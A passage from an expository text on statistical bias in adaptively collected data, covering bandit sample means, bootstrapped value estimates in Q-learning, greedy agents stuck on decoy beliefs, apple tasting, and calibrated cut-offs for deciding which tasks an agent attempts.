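Statisticians have studied the same bias in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2018) that, at any time fixed in advance, the expected value of each option's observed average is no higher than its true mean. The proof requires that better results from an option never make the learner less likely to pick it, and that when the learner passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. A clinical trial that sends more patients to the treatments that start well would also meet them, so its raw averages would tend to understate the effect of every treatment.

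Three attempts are enough to see it. An agent tries two kinds of task once each, then gives its third attempt to whichever did better, or to the first kind if they tie. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the biases in the two observed rates are

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ and −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁).

When both true rates are 0.6, the observed rates average 0.528 and 0.552.

Nie and colleagues also simulated longer runs. A greedy learner's estimate of the best option stayed too low, because it sometimes abandons that option after an unlucky start. Under lil' UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried, this bias soon disappeared.

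The title of that paper gives an incomplete picture, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) point out in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* They separate three ways in which results can influence a record:

- Optimistic sampling means that better results from an option lead to more trials of it. This biases its average down.
- Optimistic stopping means that better results end the experiment sooner. This biases the average up.
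- Optimistic choosing means that better results make an option more likely to be the one somebody reports. This also biases the average up.

For a single option, the bias has a simple formula. Let N be the number of trials and μ̂ the observed average. Each trial is worth μ in expectation, so the total payoff Nμ̂ averages μE[N]. Rearranging gives

E[μ̂] − μ = −Cov(μ̂, N) / E[N].

If longer records tend to be better ones, the average is too low. If shorter records tend to be better, it is too high.

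Suppose many agents face a task with a true success rate of 0.6. Each tries it twice, gives up if both attempts fail, and otherwise makes ten more attempts. Both attempts fail for 16% of agents, who are left with a recorded success rate of zero. Across all agents, the recorded rates average 0.52, which is the hot stove effect. But among the agents that carried on, the recorded rates average 0.62, slightly above the truth. The same experience therefore leaves agents too pessimistic on average, and the ones still attempting the task a little too optimistic. (Somebody who pooled the logs and divided all successes by all attempts would get 0.6, because the unlucky agents contribute few attempts.)

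Stopping after a success can cause a much larger error. Imagine an agent that tries family B, with its true success rate of 0.4, until it first succeeds, and then records its success rate. It succeeds at once 40% of the time and records 100%. Another 24% of the time it fails once and then succeeds, and records 50%. Over all possible runs, the recorded rate averages

μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ) = 0.61.

The average figure is above the cut-off of 0.5, so an agent that used it as its forecast would accept B tasks and lose money on them. The failures would then lower its forecast, so it would stay too optimistic only if it stopped counting results after its first success.

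The optimizer's curse is an example of optimistic choosing. If an agent tries three kinds of task four times each, and its true success rate is 0.5 for all of them, the highest of the three observed success rates averages about 0.7.

The lil' UCB algorithm combines all three effects. It favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried, stops when one option has had a set multiple of the trials of all the others combined, and reports that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average is always too high in expectation. This is consistent with the result of Nie and colleagues, which covers the same algorithm but concerns an option and a time that are both fixed in advance. The upward bias affects anyone who reads a log to find out how good the winning option is.

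Further trials remove the bias in either direction, but only for an option the learner keeps trying. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), shows that an option's average converges to its true value if its number of trials grows without limit. Growth in the expected number of trials isn't enough. Suppose a learner abandons an option for good whenever the first result is extreme, which happens 5% of the time. The expected number of trials still grows without limit, but one record in twenty consists of a single misleading result. The researchers also add a fourth source of bias, which they call rewinding. This means quoting the average from a moment picked after the fact, such as when it was highest.

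### When estimates rest on other estimates

In all these cases, an attempt reveals its true result. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, works differently. The program estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the situation the action leads to, which practitioners call bootstrapping. In Q-learning, a standard method, Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step the program moves this estimate towards a target,

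r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount, usually a little below 1, on later rewards.

Suppose starting a job gives no reward and leads to a second stage, which the agent values at 5 but which is really worth 1. With no discounting, the agent values starting the job at 5, and its update target is also 0 + 5, so it could start the job a thousand times without finding an error. The estimate falls only after the agent learns what the second stage is worth and then updates its value for the first. Comparing the original estimate with the total reward from the whole job would have revealed the error immediately.

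In a bandit problem, an agent that picks an action it overrates sees the true reward and lowers its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this "corrective feedback" and shows that Q-learning can lack it even when the agent learns from its own choices.

Their example is a tree with seven states: a root, two states below it and four leaves. The agent starts each episode at the root, goes left or right twice, and gets a reward only at the leaf. Every episode visits the root but only one of the four leaves. Yet learning has to start at the leaves, because only their values come directly from rewards. The agent copies the values higher up from its current estimates for the states below.

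Some states in the example also share parameters, as similar inputs do in a neural network, so changing the value of one changes the others. The frequent updates near the root use wrong targets and can spoil values elsewhere that were already right, so the estimates never settle. If the agent instead updates the leaves first and works upwards, it reaches the right values within a few rounds.

The problem depends on sharing parameters between states. Q-learning converges if it keeps a separate entry for every state and visits each one enough times. Kumar and colleagues prove that in some problems with 2^H states, an agent that shares parameters and learns from its own experience needs a number of updates that grows at least as fast as γ^(−H), if it converges at all, even though its model can represent the correct values almost perfectly. In a small test problem, they also found long periods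 in which error tended to grow in the states the agent visited most. When they used the true values as targets, more visits were associated with falling error until learning had finished.

Their remedy, also called DisCor, is to learn less from experiences whose targets are unreliable. A second network estimates how much error has built up in each value, using

Δ(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − target| + γΔ(s′, a′).

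Each stored experience then gets a weight proportional to exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/T), where T sets how sharply the weights differ. A 2020 test used MT10, a set of ten simulated robot tasks that one program learns together. The method's success rate was 1.5 times that of soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it modified, and it made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for soft actor-critic. The gain was small on easier standard benchmarks.

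More accurate values don't always lead to better decisions. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, built a five-state example in which going left earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while going right earns a reward of 1 and lets the agent continue. The best plan is to keep going right, for a total of 5. DisCor gives more weight to the left moves because their targets are exact. It learned more accurate values than ordinary updating but took longer to settle on the best plan. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to DisCor's weights, which don't account for how likely the current agent is to make each move.

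Agents that act on their own estimates still correct many of their errors, even with bootstrapping. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on the same stream of experience from Atari games, but let only one of each pair choose the moves. The passive network generally played much worse. In about 12 of 57 games it strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training. Because it didn't choose the moves, it couldn't try the ones it overrated and see them fail.

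When the passive network used the active network's estimates as its targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active network, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies errors but isn't their root cause. They attribute the errors more to how networks estimate the value of moves that the data rarely cover. This weakens any general claim that reinforcement learners get no corrective feedback, although DisCor's counterexample still holds.

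Later work on fixed datasets has focused on the length of the chain of estimates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with DisCor, trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour. None solved all the tasks, and making the network up to 35 times larger didn't fix the problem for the one method tested this way. Shortening the chain, for instance by adding up real rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate, helped substantially.

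Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show exactly how the errors add up along a fixed sequence of actions. Let eₜ be the gap between the estimate at step t and its one-step target. If the value at the end is known, the error in the estimate at step t is

eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1},

where H is the number of steps. If each of 200 steps is overvalued by only 0.01 relative to the next, the starting point is overvalued by 2. Each individual check looks almost perfect, so a small training error can hide a large error in the estimate that decides whether to begin.

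Using longer stretches of real rewards reduces this build-up, but the recorded actions may be worse than the ones the agent would take itself. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target through a recorded action only if the agent currently rates it at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. This method beat both one-step and fixed-length targets, especially on the longest tasks. The agents in these experiments learned from fixed records, so they could not correct their overestimates by trying the actions they overrated.

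## When an agent that never explores gets stuck

A greedy agent always takes the option that looks best on the evidence so far, and never tries another just to learn about it. Even when every attempt shows its true result, such an agent can settle permanently on the worse kind of task, which is the most extreme form of the hot stove effect. Suppose it chooses between two kinds, with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and starts by trying each once. There is a 12% chance that the better kind fails and the worse kind succeeds, which leaves records of 0% and 100%. The agent then picks the worse kind, and never goes back to the better one, because the one early success keeps the worse kind's record above zero however often it fails later.

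More trials at the start reduce the risk of getting stuck only slowly when the two kinds of task have similar success rates. The better kind is very unlikely to fail every one of many initial trials, but the agent can still abandon it for good if it falls behind the other kind and the other kind's record then holds up. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that if the agent first tries each kind N times and the two success rates are within about 1/√N of each other, the chance that it never returns to the better kind is at least a constant divided by √N. Making N a hundred times larger cuts this lower limit only to a tenth, as long as the rates are within about 1/√N of each other for the larger N too.

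### Decoys

In that example, the agent learns nothing about one kind of task from attempting the other. But agents often know something about how their options are related. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this knowledge keeps a greedy agent from getting stuck. Their agent starts with a list of possible worlds and knows that one of them is the true world. Each world assigns an average reward to every option. After each attempt, the agent uses least squares to find the world that best fits its results, then takes the option with the highest average reward in that world.

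Write f\*(a) for the true average reward of option a, and a\* for the option that is really best. A decoy is another world on the list, f′, whose best option d satisfies

f′(d) = f\*(d) < f\*(a\*).

So the decoy gives the correct value for d but wrongly ranks d as the best choice. The table shows a decoy for a coding agent that can write tests, fix bugs or port code to another language. The numbers are success rates.

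| World | Tests | Bug fixes | Porting | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True world | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | porting |
| Decoy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | tests |
| Another false world | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | bug fixes |

If the agent believes the last row, it fixes bugs, expects to succeed 70% of the time, succeeds 50% of the time, and gives up the belief. If it believes the decoy, it writes tests and succeeds 60% of the time, as it expected. The success rate for writing tests is also 60% in the true world, so the agent can't distinguish the decoy from the true world no matter how many tests it writes. It could do so only by porting, which it avoids because it expects to succeed at porting 30% of the time.

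An agent can easily end up in this position. Suppose it starts with one trial of each kind. If the porting job fails, which happens 20% of the time, the decoy fits that result better than the true world does. The two worlds agree about everything else, so results from other jobs can't change which one fits better, and the agent never ports again.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the list of possible worlds is finite, greedy choice succeeds in the long run exactly when the true world has no decoy. They measure success by regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always making the best choice.

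- If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each option, there is some chance that it takes the decoy's best option forever. Its expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of attempts.
- If there is no decoy, expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, whatever data the agent started with.

The second condition, self-identifiability, means that for every inferior option, knowing its true average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. An agent that keeps taking such an option learns its average reward and rules out every world where that average is different. In every remaining world, some other option is better, so the agent switches.

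The coding agent would meet this condition if it knew that it succeeds 80% of the time at one of the three kinds, but not which one. If it then saw its tests succeed 60% of the time, it would try another kind. With only two options, knowing the sum of their success rates is enough.

The theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and that chance may be tiny. When greedy choice does work, little of the success is due to choosing greedily. Slivkins and colleagues show that without a decoy, any agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, provided the agent avoids options it has already identified as inferior.

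### A record with no warning in it

Once the coding agent is stuck on the decoy, it is calibrated on its attempted set, and its overconfidence there is zero. This is true of every decoy, because a decoy by definition gives the true value of the option the agent keeps taking. The agent's record therefore shows no sign of the problem, and a thousand more tests would only bring its results closer to its forecasts.

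The agent's forecast for porting is too low by 0.5, so it overrates tests only relative to the alternatives. It thinks that choosing tests over porting raises its chance of success by 0.3, when it actually lowers it by 0.2. With +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, it earns 0.2 per task on average when it could earn 0.6.

An agent can get stuck like this without reasoning badly. Banihashem and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. It starts out expecting a success rate of m₁ from one option and a lower rate, m₂, from another, and it always takes the option with the higher expected rate given its results so far. They prove that the probability that it never tries the second option is at least m₁ − m₂. With expected rates of 0.7 and 0.5, that is at least 20%, however long the agent goes on.

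The proof tracks Z, the expected advantage of the first option over the second, as results come in. Z starts at m₁ − m₂, and new results leave it unchanged on average, so it still averages m₁ − m₂ if tracking stops when the agent first tries the second option. The agent tries the second option only when Z is zero or below, so the positive average must come from runs in which it never tries that option. Because Z cannot be more than 1, these runs must make up at least a fraction m₁ − m₂ of the total. The second option is actually better in some of them, unless the prior rules that out.

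### When varied tasks replace exploration

Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues looked for them in several standard problems, rounding the possible values so that the list of worlds was finite. Almost every linear problem has a decoy. In these problems, an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the agent doesn't know the weights.

Suppose an agent decides whether to plan its work (x₁ is 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't) and whether to split the job into parts (x₂, coded the same way). Its true average reward is 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, so it should do both and earn 0.7. If it believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.1, it will plan but not split. It will expect to earn 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and will actually earn 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

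The result is the same for Lipschitz problems, in which the agent knows only a limit on how much the rewards of similar options can differ. Here a decoy can be a world in which rewards fall in every direction from the agent's current choice. The agent thinks this choice is the best one, and since it never tries another, it never finds the better options.

Greedy agents can do much better when their tasks vary. In a contextual problem, the agent sees the features of each new task before it chooses. Slivkins and colleagues prove that with linear rewards there is no decoy if each option's features vary in every direction, independently of the other options' features. Even very small variations are enough. Whatever rule the agent follows, it then sees enough different combinations of features to work out all the weights, including those that matter for choices it has never made. For example,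 an agent whose success depends on the length of a task and the age of the code can learn both effects from ordinary work, as long as its tasks vary in both.

Variety doesn't help if an important feature appears in only one option. Suppose only porting involves an unfamiliar language, and the agent wrongly believes that unfamiliar languages ruin its chances. It avoids porting, and nothing in its other tasks corrects the belief. Variety also fails in Lipschitz problems, where almost every contextual problem has a decoy, because the agent learns little about tasks unlike those it attempts.

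An agent that can decline tasks needs this variety in the tasks it accepts, not just in those it is offered. If it believes that every task is a losing bet, it will decline them all, and its belief won't change no matter how varied the tasks are.

### Optimism that wears off

One way to avoid getting stuck is to rate each option more generously the less one knows about it. Upper confidence bound algorithms do this by ranking options on an index,

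index = min(1, μ̂ + √(η/n)),

where μ̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and η sets the amount of optimism. For a given number of trials, the true rate lies within √(η/n) of the observed one with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−2η).

Suppose the coding agent has written 400 tests with a 60% success rate, and has failed at its only porting job. With η = 2, the index is 0.67 for tests and 1 for porting, so the agent tries porting again. If its true success rate at porting were 0.3, the porting index would fall below 0.67 after about 15 trials, and the agent would return to writing tests. Since the true rate is 0.8, the observed rate will probably rise and the agent will keep porting.

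This optimism fades because it makes the agent run the test that can refute it. Each trial shrinks the bonus √(η/n), which halves whenever the number of trials quadruples. The agent doesn't have to believe the index to choose tasks by it, and can still forecast 0.6 for its tests.

Overconfidence that doesn't shrink with experience can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the agent adds 0.2 to its observed success rate for every kind of task, however many trials it has had. It then rates tests at 0.8 and porting at 0.2, so it still prefers tests and never ports. If it also has a fixed cut-off of 0.5, it will keep attempting tasks with true success rates between 0.3 and 0.5 and lose money on them, while learning nothing about the tasks it avoids.

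Even the right kind of optimism can be too weak to keep an agent from getting stuck. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if η stays fixed, the chance of abandoning the better option is at least of the order of e^(−cη), where c is a constant. The expected loss over T attempts is therefore at least of the order of T × e^(−cη), which grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, UCB1, the standard algorithm of this type, makes η proportional to log T, which keeps regret to the order of log T. For agents that mark uncertain options down, the chance of getting stuck is at least of the same order as for agents that take averages at face value.

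When many agents share one record, only some of them need to be optimists. Banihashem and colleagues consider customers who read all the earlier reviews, choose one of two products, and add their own review. No customer has a reason to try the less promising product just to inform later customers. But if a tenth of the customers are optimists, their purchases provide the missing evidence for everyone else. The part of the regret bound due to learning is then ten times what it would be if everyone were an optimist.

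Agents can still get stuck when each one makes several choices in a row. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies agents with some reason to explore for their own benefit, like people who try a few ways of prompting an AI system and then post what worked. Each attempt takes some effort, though possibly very little. For any fixed number of choices per agent, there is a chance that the group gives up on the better option for good.

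Over a short run, though, exploring can cost more than it is worth. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy agent that gives every option some imaginary results to start with. An option with S successes in N trials gets the score

(S + α) / (N + β),

where α is the number of imaginary successes and β the number of imaginary trials. With α = β = 4, one failed porting job leaves porting with a score of 0.8. The score for tests will drift down towards 0.6, so the agent will come back to porting. It would take three failures in a row at the start to push porting below 0.6, and the chance of that is 0.8%.

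Larger values of α and β make the agent less likely to get stuck but keep it trying poor options for longer. In simulations, an agent with well-chosen values matched or beat leading exploration methods. The agent can still get stuck, and its loss then grows with the length of the run.

### Apple tasting

In most of these problems, the agent sees a result whatever it chooses, but an agent in the attempt loop can decline a task and see nothing. The theory of apple tasting measures how many extra mistakes this one-sided feedback causes. T cases arrive one at a time, each good or bad, and the learner accepts or declines each one. It makes a mistake when it accepts a bad case or declines a good one. The learner has a list of possible rules for telling good from bad, and in the basic version one of them is exactly right. An adversary may pick the cases, so the results hold even for the worst possible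 sequence.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, who introduced the model, start with a learner that sees every outcome. It makes at most M₊ mistakes by accepting bad cases and at most M₋ by declining good ones. In 2000 they showed how to convert it into a learner with one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T M₋).

The second term comes from accepting a random share ε of the cases the learner would otherwise decline. This adds at most εT mistakes. When the learner is wrong to decline, it repeats the error about 1/ε times before a random trial exposes it, which adds M₋/ε mistakes in total. The sum is smallest when ε = √(M₋/T). With T = 10,000 cases and M₋ = 1, the learner accepts 1% of the cases it would have declined, and the second term is 200 mistakes.

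Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) show in *Apple Tasting* that the lowest expected number of mistakes a learner can achieve over T rounds always either stays below a fixed limit, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T. The √T rate doesn't occur when the learner sees every outcome.

One-sided feedback, where a learner sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts, leads to more mistakes when few kinds of case are good. If every kind is good except one, the learner can accept everything until a case turns out bad, and so makes only one mistake. Suppose instead that every kind is bad except one, and that the number of kinds is unlimited. A learner that saw every outcome could decline everything until it saw that it had turned down a good case, again making only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, a learner that declines everything never finds the good kind, and its record contains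 no failures. To find the good kind it has to accept bad cases, and its mistakes grow with √T.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, in the basic version of the problem, a learner with one-sided feedback can learn, without randomising its choices, any set of rules that a learner that sees every outcome can learn.

Devale and colleagues study the self-directed version, in which the learner sees all n cases in advance and chooses their order. They find four possible rates.

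| How mistakes grow | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Stay below a fixed limit | cases are good up to an unknown level of difficulty |
| Grow without limit, but no faster than log n | a set of rules built for the purpose |
| Grow roughly as √n | at most one kind of case on the list is good |
| Grow in proportion to n | any combination of good and bad is possible |

Devale and colleagues expected only three rates until the language model GPT-5.6 Pro pointed them to a 1999 construction that led to the second row.

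Choosing the order of tasks helps the agent most in the first row. There, an agent may be able to do every task up to some level of difficulty without knowing what that level is. If an adversary chooses the order, it can keep presenting tasks in the range where the agent is still unsure and force mistakes on a constant share of them. An agent that chooses the order itself starts with the easiest task and works upwards until it fails. After that one mistake, it declines everything harder.

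In the third row, choosing the order doesn't help much. Suppose the list has 100 kinds of task with 100 tasks of each kind, and the agent can do at most one kind. If it tries each kind once, it could fail 100 times. If it declines everything, it misses 100 successes when there is a kind it can do. Whatever strategy the agent uses, its expected number of mistakes is at least 66 for some choice of which kind, if any, it can do. Choosing the order lets an agent start with tasks it can do and work toward the limit of its ability, but it doesn't help the agent find an isolated kind of task it can do among many it can't.

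It also doesn't eliminate the mistakes caused by noise. When no rule on the list is exactly right, it makes sense to compare the learner with the best available rule, and the learner's extra mistakes grow at least as fast as √n in the worst case. For tasks ranked by difficulty, Devale and colleagues show that a learner can roughly achieve this rate, whereas an adversary that reveals the tasks one at a time can make the extra mistakes grow in proportion to n. Their method works through the tasks in an arbitrary order, so the learner doesn't need to choose the order, but it does need to see the whole list of tasks before it starts. An agent with a backlog can do this, unlike one that gets its tasks one by one.

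## What an agent can learn about when to decline

An agent that never sees the same task twice can still use its record of past forecasts and outcomes to correct its forecasts at each level of confidence and to help it decide which tasks to decline.

Researchers in machine learning study this decision as selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer. They judge such a system by its coverage (the share of tasks it accepts) and its error rate on those tasks. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually the error rate too. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage.

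*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the field to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject a case. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that a simple cut-off on a neural network's confidence works well for image recognition. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, their system accepted 60% of the images, and its top five guesses missed the right label for only 2% of those.

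Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, apply Chow's rule to software that can either act or pass a case to a person. If a wrong action costs Cₑ and a review costs Cᵣ, the software should act when its chance of being right is above

1 − Cᵣ / Cₑ.

When the loss from an error is ten times the loss from a review, the cut-off is 0.9. The calculation is the same as the earlier break-even one, with review replacing declining. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other rule that uses only the forecasts has a lower expected loss.

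The rule can do badly when the forecasts are not calibrated. Brom and Weigang tried it on Laya, an open model that chooses among options described in text. When they counted an error as equal to ten reviews, acting on Laya's raw confidence gave an average loss of 0.99 reviews per case, hardly better than sending every case to a person. Recalibration reduced this to 0.79. When they counted an error as equal to a hundred reviews, recalibration reduced the loss from 3.04 to 1.28, which is still worse than reviewing everything. A correction that works on average can leave errors among the most confident forecasts, and the agent acts only on those when the cut-off is very high.

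### What a log of attempts shows

Suppose 800 new tasks arrive, with stakes of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The agent declines half of them because it forecasts a chance of success of 0.5 or less. It attempts the other 400, which are spread evenly over four forecast levels.

| Forecast | Success rate | Gain per attempt | Coverage if the agent accepts this level and above | Error rate on accepted tasks | Total gain |
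| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 12.5% | 30% | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | +0.16 | 25% | 36% | 56 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 37.5% | 41% | 52 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 50% | 46% | 32 |

On the tasks it attempted, the agent's average forecast was 0.75 and its success rate was 0.54, so it was overconfident by 0.21. It recalibrates by replacing each forecast with the success rate observed at that level. Only the top two levels then stay above the break-even point of 0.5. If the agent attempts only tasks at those two levels, it gains 56 from a similar batch instead of 32. An agent that looked only at its overall success rate would have no reason to decline the lower levels, because 0.54 is above the break-even point even though half of the levels produce a loss.

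If the forecast alone decided which tasks the agent attempted, the agent can fill in every row of the table without trying the stricter cut-offs, because its log already contains the tasks that would pass them. It can't do this for a looser cut-off. If it had accepted all 800 tasks, its error rate could have been anything from 23% to 73%, depending on how it did on the 400 it declined. So an overconfident agent can learn from its log to accept fewer tasks, as some of the language models tested by Barkan and colleagues did after failures, but an underconfident agent can't use its log to learn to accept more.

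An agent can guess its success rate below the cut-off by extending the pattern above it. The straight line that best fits the four levels puts the success rate 0.21 below the forecast, which implies a rate of 0.29 for tasks forecast at 0.5. If that estimate is correct, the agent was right to decline those tasks, but nothing in the log can test it. In the earlier example of three task families, family C had a forecast of 0.3, so this line would predict a success rate of 0.09, but the true rate was 0.6.

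### A cut-off that only rises

Once the agent raises its cut-off, it stops attempting tasks at the 0.6 and 0.7 levels, so their recorded success rates stay at 0.40 and 0.48. Suppose the agent then gets better tools, which raise its true success rate by 0.15 at every level, while its raw forecasts stay the same. It still attempts tasks at the top two levels and soon learns that their success rates are now 0.73 and 0.85. The rates at the lower two have risen to 0.55 and 0.63, which makes those tasks profitable, but the agent still declines them. It gains 116 from each batch, when it could gain 152 by attempting tasks at all four levels.

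The agent began overconfident on the tasks it attempted and is now underconfident on the ones it has stopped attempting. If its success rates had fallen instead, it would have learned from failures at the top two levels to raise the cut-off again. It might infer that an improvement at the top two levels probably extends to the others. That would be correct here, but if the improvement had come from practice, it might apply only to the sorts of task the agent had practised.

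Bad luck can have the same effect as a later improvement. At the 0.7 level, the agent succeeded at 48 tasks out of 100. If every true rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about one chance in three that the true rate is above 0.5. If the agent declines all tasks at that level from then on, it will never find out. This is the hot stove effect again, with forecast levels instead of kinds of task.

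*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a decision-maker can stay too strict when it learns only from the cases it accepts. If it starts with a rule stricter than the best one, and no update ever accepts a case that the previous rule would have rejected, it never reaches the best rule. Learning methods that change only in response to errors behave this way when they make no errors on the accepted cases.

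They also simulated a bank that knew applicants' credit scores but not how the scores related to repayment. The bank wanted to lend to applicants whose chance of repaying was above 70%. It first lent to applicants above a fixed score, fitted a model to the results, and then lent wherever the model predicted a high enough chance. When the initial cut-off was 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was practically useless however much data the bank collected. With a more lenient start, the rule could come close to the best one. So a bank can extend a pattern below its cut-off, but only if the borrowers it accepts vary enough for it to get the pattern right. As a remedy, Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every sort of applicant at least a small chance of being accepted.

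Some learning algorithms are designed not to change how they predict after abstaining. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026), for example, an algorithm that abstains receives no label and leaves its prediction weights unchanged.

Freezing a belief isn't always a mistake, however. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a decision-maker who can't tell cases apart and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the decision-maker should accept as long as its estimated success rate is above a cut-off cₙ, where n is the amount of evidence behind the estimate. The cut-off starts low and rises towards the break-even point c as evidence accumulates:

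cₙ ≤ cₙ₊₁ ≤ … ≤ c.

Early leniency is worthwhile because a success can lead to many later gains. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.4 for some level and treats this as a record of two successes in five attempts. At stakes of +1 and −1, one more attempt loses 0.2 on average. But there is a 20% chance that the next two attempts both succeed, which would raise the forecast to 4/7. If a hundred more such tasks then arrived, attempting them would gain about 14 in total on average, so trying is worth about 2.7 overall.

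When the estimate falls below the cut-off, the decision-maker stops accepting for good, and its belief no longer changes. It loses some good options this way, but Wei's result implies that a decision-maker who discounts the future would give up more reward than it gained by preventing every such loss. A decision-maker who cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future should never stop accepting completely.

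### How many outcomes a cut-off needs

Even moving to a stricter cut-off can fail if the log is short. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 99% of the tasks it accepts. The obvious method is to pick the lowest cut-off at which its observed success rate reaches 99%. Brom and Weigang tested this method in 190 settings, drawing many samples of past cases in each. In 147 of them, the true accuracy fell short of the target in clearly more than the permitted 5% of samples. In their main comparison, it fell short in 39% to 53% of samples wherever the target was hard to meet.

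This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the options being chosen among are cut-offs. The method stops at the cut-off where the observed accuracy just reaches the target, and the true accuracy there is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

A stricter method, Learn then Test, accepts a cut-off only if its results would be unlikely had the true accuracy been below the target. It passed in all 190 settings but failed two of six tests on newly collected cases. It also lets the model decide fewer cases on its own. With a target of 99%, Jev, a commercial model of the same type as Laya, decided 338 of every 1,000 Portuguese requests, compared with 848 under the obvious method.

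The amount of evidence an agent needs depends heavily on the target. With a flat prior and no failures at all, an agent can be 95% sure that its success rate is above α once its number of successes reaches

ln(0.05) / ln(α) − 1,

rounded up. This comes to 298 for a target of 99%, 58 for 95%, and only 4 for the break-even rate of 50%. So an agent whose failures cost no more than its successes earn can soon find a profitable cut-off. One that may fail only once in a hundred tasks needs hundreds of outcomes, and a high cut-off makes them slow to arrive.

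### Levels and rankings

Recalibration worked in the example because the agent's forecasts were already in the right order, and the only problem was that they were too high. A correction that preserves the order doesn't change which tasks the agent accepts at any given coverage, so the agent makes the same errors.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a system falls short of one that ranks every success above every failure. In the example, 216 of the 400 attempts succeeded, so an agent with a perfect ranking would attempt only those tasks and gain 216, whereas recalibration raises the gain only to 56. Part of this gap is due to chance that no forecaster could predict. But in the paper's tests on image classification, temperature scaling, a standard form of recalibration, made the confidence levels more accurate and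 left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which changes the ranking, closed more of the gap than any other method tested.

An agent whose forecasts contain no information about success gains very little from recalibration. Suppose tasks at all four levels succeed 54% of the time. The agent recalibrates every forecast to 0.54 and learns to attempt every task if the cut-off is 0.5 and none if it is 0.6. It can't tell which tasks are more likely to succeed. The agent in the table has the same overall success rate, but at a cut-off of 0.6 it could still gain by attempting tasks at its top level.

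A chance-level AUROC doesn't always mean that forecasts contain no information. The AUROC was 0.5 over the three task families. If the agent could see outcomes for all three, it could replace its forecasts of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, which would also correct their order. It can't do this because it declines C and so doesn't see C's outcomes.

To rank tasks better, an agent usually needs to know more about them or make better use of what it knows. Brom and Weigang prove that the information available when the agent decides limits its accuracy at a given coverage, whatever cut-off it uses. The agent may also have to choose between measures of confidence, such as the score of its best answer or that answer's lead over the runner-up. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that the agent can't determine from the scores alone which measure selects better, because two situations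 can produce identical scores and the same overall accuracy yet favour opposite measures. The agent needs outcomes to distinguish them, but a new measure may favour tasks it has been declining, for which it has no outcomes.

### Errors within a forecast level

Grouping tasks by forecast hides differences between them, which can cost the agent money both at levels it attempts and at levels it declines. Suppose half the tasks at the 0.8 level are in Python, with a success rate of 0.78, and half are in an old programming language, with a success rate of 0.38. After recalibration, the agent forecasts 0.58 for all of them and attempts them all. On average, it gains 0.56 on each Python task and loses 0.24 on each of the others. The 0.7 level might contain a similar mixture, with rates of 0.68 and 0.28. These average 0.48, so the agent now declines the whole level, including the Python tasks, which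 would earn an average of 0.36 each.

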